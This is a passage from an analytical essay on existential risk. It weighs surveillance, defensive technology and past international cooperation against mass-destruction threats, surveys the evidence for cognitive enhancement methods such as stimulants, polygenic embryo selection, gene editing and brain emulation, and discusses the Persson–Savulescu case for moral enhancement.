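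Bostrom also asks whether changing people's motives could help, which bears directly on proposals for moral enhancement. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. For example, suppose 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the attackers to 5,000 prevents disaster only if more than 5,000 are needed, which has about a 7.5 per cent chance. If one attacker is enough, changing motives will hardly help unless it reaches every such person.

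Changing motives would do more good where only a few people or governments can cause mass destruction. Better screening of scientists could delay the danger by a few years while a dangerous technique still needs a specialised laboratory. Bostrom would worry much less about the nuclear stand-off if the rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. The character of a few leaders therefore matters more than the average character of the population, at least for the danger of war.

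### Surveillance and the risk of lasting tyranny

To address the danger from individuals, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Every country would have to take part, because someone in a single unmonitored country could release a virus that killed billions.

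Bostrom suggests building the capacity for surveillance before there is proof of a black ball, and leaving most of it unused, because the warning could be as short as hours or days. For example, someone might publish a biological result one week, and someone else might explain online the next week how to turn it into a weapon. Building the system in advance makes the proposal more troubling, and Bostrom admits that it would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of total control that somebody would only have to switch on.

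If a cruel movement captured a world government, it would have no rivals abroad, and its subjects could not flee to another country as some can from a national dictatorship. The new rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom proposes designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before it can operate, and so that officials see only the information they need. He leaves open how likely this is to work and whether, overall, the protection is worth the danger.

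Under his own broad definition, permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe. Surveillance, like superintelligence, therefore has to remove more risk than it adds, and nobody has good estimates of either amount. Someone who cared only about the survival of the species might accept a surveillance system that someone who cared about humanity's potential would reject.

Domestic surveillance would not prevent war between great powers either, and might even make it worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own citizens. To prevent such wars, he wants a global authority that could order the dismantling of all nuclear weapons and inspect every country, or keep an arsenal of its own to deter cheats. He regards the Cold War as evidence of how hard this would be. Both superpowers accepted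 that they might be annihilated at any time, and decades of effort still produced only limited disarmament.

### Defences that do not require watching everyone

People could try to make attacks fail instead of stopping every attacker. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls his approach "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralisation or democracy. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't need a single powerful body to run them. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software.

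Air filters show the appeal of this approach. A good filter removes a virus whether it came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist, so it can protect people from an attack even if nobody has identified the attacker. Filters also have everyday benefits, for example fewer colds, so people have a reason to install them even if they think an engineered pandemic is unlikely.

Bostrom has long recommended something similar under the name "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if every possible invention eventually arrives, because the order matters. A vaccine does far more good if it arrives a year before a new virus than a year after. In biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not own the machines themselves. He would combine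 this with background checks for staff in some laboratories and better tracking of key equipment. These measures restrict far fewer people than requiring everyone to wear a camera.

Some weapons might defeat any defence. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a cheap, simple method by which an ordinary person or small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one eventually if science continues under its present institutions. Whether a method counts as one often depends on what else exists. For example, a virus might kill most of one population but not harm another that is already immune. But he thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that are extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people build. He worries more about machines that copy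 themselves out of control than about a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he finds implausible. The only protection against a dominant recipe might be never to develop the science behind it.

Researchers accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, much more lethal to mice, and Nielsen reports that later work largely perfected the effect, even in vaccinated animals. He notes the concern that a similar change could do the same to human smallpox. A defence that depends on an existing vaccine is therefore less secure than one that blocks airborne transmission.

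Despite all this, Nielsen says that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the wider problem to future generations, because people have coped surprisingly well with the dangers science has created. He is worried now because he expects superintelligence, which others hope will rescue humanity, to speed up the discovery of new weapons. He also warns that raising human intelligence could create new opportunities for misuse.

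### What people have already achieved

Unenhanced humans' work on asteroids gives some support to Nielsen's cautious optimism. In 1998, the United States Congress asked NASA to find at least 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and astronomers had done so by about 2011. None of the large asteroids they found is known to be on course to hit Earth in the next century. An asteroid of this size hits Earth only about once every half a million years, according to an estimate that Verdoux cites, so the risk was small, but the survey dealt with most of it cheaply and without any new form of government. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit around a larger one. Some dangers from space remain, including comets that would give little warning.

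Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization stepped up its vaccination campaign in 1967, when the disease was still infecting more than ten million people a year. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. But smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it had no animal host, its symptoms were easy to see and the vaccine worked well. Someone designing a biological weapon would try to avoid all three weaknesses. Smallpox was also never likely to kill everyone, so its eradication is better evidence of what health workers can organise than of how much they have reduced the risk of extinction.

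The Montreal Protocol of 1987 came closer to the kind of cooperation that Bostrom thinks is missing. Governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Bostrom notes that the same chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty also removed a threat to the climate. But fairly few companies made these chemicals, and substitutes were available. Carbon dioxide comes from most of the world economy, and agreements to reduce it have achieved much less.

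Nuclear weapons are the most important test, because governments had strong reasons to keep them. The number of warheads fell from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 by 2025, and no country has used one in war since 1945. But the chance of a nuclear war doesn't fall in proportion to the number of warheads, and 12,000 are still enough to devastate civilisation. New START, which had capped the long-range arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Bostrom cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and AI could make it easier to find and destroy an enemy's weapons before they are launched. That would weaken the main reason to believe that neither side would strike first.

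Experts disagree about how likely nuclear war between the superpowers was. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on known near misses, that it was more likely than not. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the probability had always been low. If they are right, ordinary deterrence and diplomacy worked well, but if the other estimate is closer to the truth, institutions failed to control the danger and the world was lucky.

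### Treaties without inspectors

Restraint by treaty has failed most clearly in biology, where much of Walker's fear lies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections to check that countries obey. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, its products included smallpox, which the Soviet government had proposed eradicating in 1958. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued in breach of the convention. Negotiations on verification collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

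Biology is harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Enriching uranium takes specialised plants, and inspectors can measure their output. A laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment needed to grow a biological weapon, and it can quickly hide or destroy the evidence. Even perfect inspections of governments would miss a small group working in an ordinary building. The Biological Weapons Convention still has some value because it supports a strong taboo against these weapons, and Bostrom recommends strengthening it. But the taboo has the least influence on people intent on causing a catastrophe. Proposals to ban superintelligence also depend on whether inspectors could detect violations.

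Restraint has worked best when the danger was visible, the suppliers were few and a substitute was available. Defences can also protect people from natural diseases and unknown attackers, but nobody has an adequate defence against a large nuclear attack. These methods leave three serious dangers: a biological weapon that a few people could make in secret and that vaccines and filters could not stop, a war between great powers that refuse to disarm, and an accident with a technology whose danger nobody had noticed. The biological weapon would threaten the species most directly if it could reach even isolated communities.

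Walker is therefore right that present safeguards are inadequate, but he hasn't shown that humanity must create posthumans to improve them. Governments have barely tried some of the cheaper measures, such as cleaner air in public buildings and strict checks on orders for DNA. Enhancement alone wouldn't be sufficient either, since one unenhanced person with a sufficiently terrible weapon could still destroy humanity. It might help most indirectly, by producing scientists who could invent defences no one has yet found or notice a hidden danger in time. How much it could help in this way depends on how far people's intelligence can be raised.

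## How far genes, drugs and brain emulation could raise intelligence

Strong cognitive enhancement starts at a gain of about 30 IQ points, and no method available today comes close to that. Some people who want enhancement for the sake of humanity's survival aim much higher. Benson-Tilsen, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), wants to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion reaches that level, so probably nobody alive does. He thinks that building AI safely will require solving philosophical problems that are too hard for the present population to solve in the few decades available.

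### Drugs, training and schooling

Stimulants give healthy adults small benefits at most. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled single-dose trials in a 2020 meta-analysis and found that modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, improved test performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. Methylphenidate's effect would be about 3 points on the IQ scale, but it came mostly from better recall and attention, which aren't the same as the ability to solve hard problems.

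The drugs may even make people worse at solving problems. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 adults the same three drugs and a placebo on different days, then asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in an imaginary knapsack. People on the drugs put in more effort but made worse choices. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. The experiment was small, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to speed up science with pills, since scientists are usually good at such problems already.

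Brain training has a similar record. Jacky Au and colleagues estimated in 2015 that practising a demanding memory task added 3 or 4 IQ points. A year later, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed 87 publications and found no convincing gain in general intelligence when the comparison group also did a training task. People improved at the exercises and at similar ones, but at little else.

Ordinary schooling works better. In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of education added 1 to 5 IQ points. Extra schooling matters a good deal where children leave school early, but it offers much less to future researchers, who already spend about 20 years in education.

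Small gains could still be valuable if enough people had them. Slate quotes Bostrom's calculation that a 1 per cent improvement in the thinking of the world's ten million scientists would speed up research about as much as adding 100,000 scientists. But nobody has shown that any drug produces such an improvement in working scientists.

Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs and brain training as "weaksauce". He gives what he calls Algernon's law as a reason to expect little from simple interventions: if a small change to the brain made people cleverer without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. The argument has exceptions, though. A brain that burned more energy might have starved its owner 50,000 years ago but would do a well-fed adult very little harm now. Evolution also never removes all slightly harmful genetic variants, so people differ in how many they carry, and parents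 could in principle select for children who carry fewer.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection uses these differences. Doctors collect eggs from the mother and fertilise them in a laboratory, as in any in vitro fertilisation (IVF). After about five days, they take a few cells from each embryo and a laboratory reads the DNA. A computer then calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

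score = *w*₁ × *c*₁ + *w*₂ × *c*₂ + … .

Here *c* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and *w* is that variant's weight. Researchers get the weights by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, and the clinic transfers it to the womb.

The expected gain over an average embryo is

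gain = *E*(*n*) × *s*.

*E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, where *n* is the number of embryos. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The other term, *s*, is the spread of predicted IQ among siblings. If the score explains a share *R*² of the variance in IQ, the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √*R*² across the population. Only half of the genetic variance lies within families, so among siblings the figure is

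*s* = 15 × √*R*² ÷ √2.

For ten embryos and a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance, the gain is 15 × √0.05 ÷ √2 × 1.54, or about 3.6 IQ points. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Number of embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 14% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

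A better polygenic score helps more than extra embryos do. Quadrupling the variance it explains doubles the gain, whereas going from ten embryos to 1,000 only slightly more than doubles it. No combination in the table reaches 30 IQ points.

The right-hand column matches the most influential early projection. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The estimate assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, according to a blog post on the work, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). The formula gives that spread if a score explains half of the variance in IQ. No score came near that in 2014, so the estimate describes what nearly perfect genetic prediction might achieve.

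Five years later, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested real genetic scores in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They used the DNA of 919 young Greek men to simulate the embryos of randomly matched couples. Their score for IQ explained 4.3 per cent of the variance. Choosing the best of ten simulated embryos gave a predicted gain of about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, the typical number in an IVF cycle, gave about 2.5.

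They also tested the method on 28 real families with an average of nearly ten adult children each, treating the siblings as if they were embryos. They used height because they had no IQ data. The average gain matched the theory, but the child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families. In five families, that child was shorter than the family's average. Genetic scores predicted IQ much less accurately than height, so the results of selecting for intelligence would have been even less predictable.

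### Why real gains may be smaller

Polygenic scores predict partly through the child's home, not just the child's own genes. Parents with variants linked to longer education tend to pass them on, but also to own more books and earn more money. Comparing children from different families mixes the two influences. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so only the direct effect of their genes matters when choosing between them. For this reason, the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, considers tests on siblings especially important for companies that sell embryo screening.

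A large study of siblings estimated that common genetic variants directly account for 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses this estimate to calculate that selecting from ten embryos would gain only about 6 IQ points, even with the best possible polygenic score based on common variants. He points out that a person's IQ result typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later.

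Most couples also have fewer than ten embryos to choose from. Karavani and colleagues report that about 35 per cent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 per cent when she is 40. The best embryo may then fail to implant, leaving the couple with the second or third best. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, models these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* using data from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, the losses reduced the expected gain from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

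Selecting for intelligence may bring unwanted traits, since some variants linked to higher IQ also raise the risk of autism and anorexia. Selecting for several traits at once also reduces the gain in each. If parents give ten unrelated traits equal weight, the gain in each is about a third of what they would get by selecting for that trait alone.

### What screening companies claim

Companies now sell the method despite these problems. Herasight screens embryos for traits including height, longevity and IQ, according to Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. In September 2026, its rival Nucleus Genomics announced new scores that it claimed could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That figure is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Choosing the best of ten embryos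 instead of an average one gains about 7 points, and choosing the best of five gains about 5.

The claim of 7 points is at least consistent with the accuracy Nucleus reports. The company says its score explains 19 per cent of the differences in ability between siblings. If siblings' IQs correlate at the typical figure of about 0.5, using a score that accurate to choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos would produce a gain of about 7 points. Researchers who tested another commercial score report nearly the same accuracy.

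But both results rely on a correction for errors in the test. Nucleus used a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British adults. Volunteers have two minutes to answer 13 questions, so luck and lapses of attention affect the results. The correction estimates how well the polygenic score would predict the ability behind the test if the test were perfectly reliable. Estimating this is reasonable, and it could account for much of the difference between Nucleus's 7 points and Gusev's ceiling of 6, but it also makes the claim harder to check. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues expected gains of 7 points only after studies of about ten million people, and Nucleus's intelligence score used data from about 500,000.

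One week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both could be partly right, because a score can raise the average result and still usually miss the brightest embryo, just as height scores usually missed the tallest sibling in the 28 families. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further in December 2025, concluding that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening. The first baby from polygenic selection was born in 2020, so there are no results from adults. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the data come from modelling.

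Laws on embryo testing vary widely. Karavani and colleagues reported in 2019 that the United States did not regulate what parents could test embryos for, that much of Europe allowed testing only for a high risk of serious disease, and that China and Israel prohibited selection for traits.

Even gains of 5 points could noticeably increase the number of people with exceptionally high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, and raising a group's average by 5 points would make its members nearly three times as likely to exceed 145. But Branwen doubts that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever go through IVF for this. If one child in ten gained 5 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by roughly 18 per cent. That might help science, but it would not produce the people Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

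### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Larger gains require more embryos, and doctors cannot safely collect many more eggs from a woman. Making eggs in the laboratory would remove that limit. Scientists can turn a skin cell into a stem cell, which can multiply almost indefinitely, but they would then have to turn the stem cells into eggs.

In 2016, a Japanese team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi made mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory, and some of the resulting embryos grew into fertile adults. In 2023, Hayashi's group made eggs from the cells of male mice. Seven of the 630 embryos transferred to surrogate mothers became pups.

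Human cells have proved harder. By the end of 2025, researchers had made early precursors of human eggs and sperm, but no mature ones that could safely produce a child. A team in Oregon tried a shortcut that year by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and making the eggs discard half of the transferred chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the 82 eggs developed into embryos about six days old, all with abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up one donated egg for each new one, so it would not provide hundreds of embryos.

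The main missing step is correcting the chemical marks on the DNA that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different patterns of these marks, and an embryo with the wrong pattern may die or develop badly. Benson-Tilsen considers correcting the marks the main obstacle to all his preferred methods. The EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* page cites a median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, that the first baby from lab-grown eggs or sperm will be born by 2033. British law would not currently allow this, because clinics may only use eggs and sperm from a person's ovaries or testes. The United States has no specific ban, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would almost certainly expect to approve the method first.

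With the accuracy Nucleus claims, choosing the best of 100 embryos would add about 12 IQ points, and choosing the best of 1,000 would add about 15. A clinic would also have to make and test all those embryos. Eggs made from stem cells matter much more for strong enhancement because they would allow repeated selection.

### Selecting repeatedly

Iterated embryo selection would compress several generations of breeding into a few years. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would repeat this until the gains were large enough, and only the last embryos would become children. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. According to Slate, they estimated that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by as many as 130 points.

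Like their 11.5 points, that figure assumes far better prediction than anyone has achieved. At 7 points a round, five rounds would add at most 35 points, and probably less, because each round uses up some of the variation that selection depends on. Benson-Tilsen makes a more modest calculation for methods of this type. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variance has a correlation of about 0.35 with IQ, which he rounds down to a third. Raising the score by ten of its own standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. A child of average parents would then have an IQ of about 150, far below his target of seven standard deviations.

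Nobody in the data has a polygenic score ten standard deviations above average, so the calculation assumes that effects measured among ordinary people keep adding up far outside the normal range. Animal breeding shows that this can happen. In one comparison, meat chickens of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as those of a 1957 strain raised on the same feed. But farmers could see their results in every generation and correct mistakes, while scientists selecting embryos in dishes would not see a grown person until the process had finished. Karavani and colleagues also warn that breeding for growth has given meat chickens serious health problems.

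Nobody has carried out several rounds in human cells, and the method first needs a reliable way to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. It would face the same legal barriers, and perhaps more objections from parents. Shulman and Bostrom note that avoiding inbreeding would require many donors, which would make the child less closely related to the couple raising it.

### Choosing chromosomes

Chromosome selection could produce large gains in one generation. Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one from each pair, usually after the two have swapped some segments. An embryo normally gets a mixture of better and worse chromosomes, whose effects largely cancel out. If scientists could pick the better one from every pair, the gain would be about five times the spread among siblings under the assumptions of the earlier formula, compared with 1.54 times for choosing the best of ten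 embryos. This is about 12 points with a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance, and about 24 with the accuracy Nucleus claims. Branwen estimates about 30.

Scientists have been able to move single chromosomes between cultured cells for decades. They can read a sperm's DNA, but doing so destroys the sperm. An egg is easier because it discards chromosomes into a small neighbouring cell as it matures, and reading those shows roughly what the egg has kept. No one has assembled a healthy human embryo from selected chromosomes. Anyone attempting it would also need to preserve the chemical marks on the chromosomes, and British law would bar a clinic from using eggs or sperm altered in this way.

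### Editing embryos

Scientists could also change an embryo's DNA directly instead of choosing among existing combinations of genes. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos. He had tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV by disabling one gene, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University later found that cutting the DNA of human embryos at a single site often made them lose part or all of a chromosome. Newer editing tools avoid cutting both strands of the DNA and should be safer, but they can still make unintended changes.

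Intelligence is particularly difficult to raise by gene editing because each common variant has a small effect. If an average edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 30 points would require 150 correct edits. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause the difference. A polygenic score can work well using variants that are merely near the causal ones, but editing those nearby variants would do nothing.

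The biotechnology company eGenesis has produced pigs with 69 genetic edits so that surgeons can transplant their kidneys into people. Of those edits, 59 disabled copies of the same viral sequence, which is much easier than changing 59 different sequences. The company edited cultured cells and cloned the pigs from them, so it could discard any cells that had gone wrong. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away".

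Heritable editing also faces the strictest laws. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly allowed it. In the United States, a rule that Congress attaches to the annual budget prevents the FDA from considering an application for a trial.

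Apart from brain-computer interfaces, the most ambitious way to raise the intelligence of people already alive would be to edit genes in their brain cells. Benson-Tilsen suggests an optimistic upper limit of two or three standard deviations for the gain, but the editing tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons. Many of the relevant genes also have their effect during childhood, so changing them in adults might do little.

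### Emulating a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would involve scanning a particular person's brain and building a computer simulation detailed enough to behave as that brain would. A working emulation might not be cleverer than the original at first, but it could run faster and copy itself. An emulation running at ten times normal speed would do a decade of thinking in a year. Researchers could also test changes to one copy and keep those that improved its thinking.

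By the end of 2025, the largest brains that scientists had mapped completely were those of fruit flies. A map published in 2024 shows about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many. In 2025, an American project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about a five-hundredth of the whole organ, with more than 500 million connections. An earlier scan of a cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a scan of a complete human brain would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes.

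A wiring map leaves out much of what makes a brain work, so more storage wouldn't solve the problem. The map doesn't directly show how strong each connection is, how chemical signals change a neuron's behaviour or how connections change with learning. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons, but they still cannot fully reproduce its behaviour. Simple simulations based on the fly map have correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, which is progress but still far from reproducing a mind. Benson-Tilsen thinks the processes inside neurons that last more than about five seconds are essential to thought and especially poorly understood.

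He also considers emulation more dangerous than the other methods. An incomplete emulation might think well enough to be a major advance towards AGI without having a person's values. Brain structures beneath the cortex play a large role in motivation, and he expects them to be harder to model because their physiology is more varied. A faulty emulation could also run on as many computers as its owners, or the emulation itself, could obtain, whereas an enhanced person has only one brain and one lifetime.

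These dangers have affected which projects Benson-Tilsen would support. In 2026, he was one of the advisers recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, which planned to give $2–4 million to projects on "human self-enhancement and empowerment". He wrote in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026) that he would have to change his mind about safety before recommending a brain emulation project. He favoured work on reproductive genetics, including the chemical marks on eggs and sperm, and was also open to studies of ethics and regulation. He had little interest in methods that could provide a small gain at best.

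Commercial investors have so far put more money into the methods with smaller gains. Nucleus alone has raised about $32 million, at least eight times what the fund planned to give the whole field that year. Some of the science behind strong enhancement may advance without support from people worried about extinction, because fertility researchers want to make eggs from stem cells to help infertile couples.

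The table compares the methods. Its time estimates start in 2026 and allow about 25 years for a child to grow up and train as a researcher. The estimates for methods that don't yet work in humans are rough guesses.

| Method | Likely gain in IQ points | Evidence | Years until an enhanced person could do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | 0 to 3, perhaps none on hard problems | Trials in healthy adults | 0 |
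| Brain training | About 0 | Many trials | 0 |
| Best of 5 to 10 embryos | 2 to 7, less after IVF losses | Simulations and tests on adult siblings | About 25 |
| Best of 100 to 1,000 embryos from stem-cell eggs | 10 to 15 | Stem-cell eggs work in mice | 30 or more |
| Chromosome selection | 12 to 30 | Calculations and work on cultured cells | 35 or more |
| Repeated embryo selection | 30 or more | Calculations and ordinary animal breeding | 35 or more |
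| Embryo editing | Under 1 with a few edits; 30 or more with hundreds | A few births with single-gene edits; many edits in pigs | 35 or more |
| Gene editing in adult brains | Unknown; optimistic ceiling of 30 to 45 | No trials for intelligence | Unknown, but no childhood needed |
| Whole brain emulation | Unknown; mainly more speed and more copies | Complete maps of fly brains | Unknown, probably decades |

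## Enhancement when destruction becomes easier, and the case for better morals

If strong cognitive enhancement ever works, more people will be able to design vaccines and viruses. Walker treated the growing power of small groups as a reason to create posthumans. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu started from the same danger but came close to the opposite conclusion, arguing that making people more intelligent would increase it unless their moral character improved too.

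### The 2008 argument

Their argument has five steps, which Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes before attacking them. In plainer words, they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would make science advance faster.
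3. Among billions of people, a few are bound to be immoral enough to do this, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem, until effective moral enhancement arrives.

The words "in one respect" matter because science also protects people. The argument identifies a drawback of cognitive enhancement but doesn't show that it outweighs the benefit.

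John Harris, a British philosopher who supports most other kinds of enhancement, calls the first step "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said it is almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly. Harris replies with Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a plane carrying 290 people. He adds that a government can vote in minutes to pay for vaccines that save thousands or even millions of lives.

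Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), answer that most people never get the chance to save several lives at once, because others have to be in danger first, whereas anyone driving through a city could kill several people by steering into a crowd. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017), they argue more generally that a random change to a working system is far more likely to damage it than to improve it.

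They are right about how often the opportunities arise and about the extreme case, since one act might end all human life but no single act could guarantee that it continues forever. But defenders only have to prevent the harm, not do an equal amount of good. Schuringa only had to stop one bomb. The danger therefore depends on how many people could attack, how often they would try and how often someone would stop them.

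### A model of many potential destroyers

Let *N* be the number of people able to destroy civilisation, *p* the average probability that one of them tries in a given year, and *d* the share of attempts that defences stop. If people act independently, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a year is

1 − (1 − *p* × (1 − *d*))^*N*,

which is very close to *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) when the result is small.

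Suppose *p* is one in a billion and there are no defences. If 1,000 people have the means, the chance of disaster is one in a million a year, about the same as Ord's figure for all natural extinction risks. If a million people do, it is one in a thousand a year, or about 10 per cent a century. Persson and Savulescu expect "perhaps millions" of people to gain such power this century. The table shows the chance of disaster over 100 years.

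| People with the means | No defences | Defences stop 90% | Defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |

If cognitive enhancement multiplies *N*, the number of people able to make the weapon, by ten, the share of attempts that get through must fall tenfold to keep the danger the same. Defences that used to stop 90 per cent of attempts would have to stop 99 per cent. A fairly modest enhancement could have this effect. If only people with an IQ above 145 could make the weapon, then after raising everyone's IQ by 12 points, about ten times as many people could make it.

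There would also be about ten times as many potential defenders above that level, but they wouldn't necessarily let through a tenth as many attacks. Defenders have the advantage of being able to share their work. Thousands of scientists can contribute to a vaccine that protects everyone, while a secretive attacker has few collaborators. But an attacker can choose the time and the weapon, and has to succeed only once.

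*N* could also grow without any enhancement. Persson and Savulescu note that the results of the mousepox experiment are freely available online. Clear instructions and cheap equipment reduce the ability an attacker needs, so millions of people might become able to kill on a vast scale even if nobody became more intelligent. Holding back cognitive enhancement would then do little to limit the number of attackers and would deprive defenders of help.

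The one-in-a-billion figure is an assumption, and it would imply about eight attempts a year if all eight billion people had the means. The closest thing to evidence comes from groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited trained scientists and wanted to cause mass death. In 1993, its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but they used a strain meant for animal vaccines and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Two years later, they released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The anthrax attack failed because the attackers lacked skill, so more capable attackers could have done far more harm.

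The model is crude because it treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed and leaves out governments, which have far more resources than individuals. It also covers the risk of civilisation being destroyed, and the risk of extinction would be lower. It still helps distinguish the two kinds of enhancement. Moral enhancement is supposed to reduce *p*, whereas cognitive enhancement could raise *N* and *d*, and might also change *p*.

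### Whether cognitive enhancement should wait

Moral enhancement by drugs or genes doesn't exist yet, and developing it would take a lot of research. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that this creates a dilemma for Persson and Savulescu. If science continues, it may give a malicious minority the weapons they want. If it stops, nobody will discover how to make people more moral. She thinks cognitive enhancement is the most likely way to speed up the necessary research, so delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement.

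Fenton also objects to their comparison with a lottery. They say it would be "almost crazy" to accept a 1 per cent chance of losing everything for a 2 per cent chance of winning a small amount, and they think scientific progress is a similarly bad bet for people whose lives are already good. Fenton replies that many people's lives are not good, and that people facing disease, disability and crop failure have much more to gain. She adds that refusing enhancement might itself lead to human extinction, for instance if only more capable scientists could deal with climate change in time.

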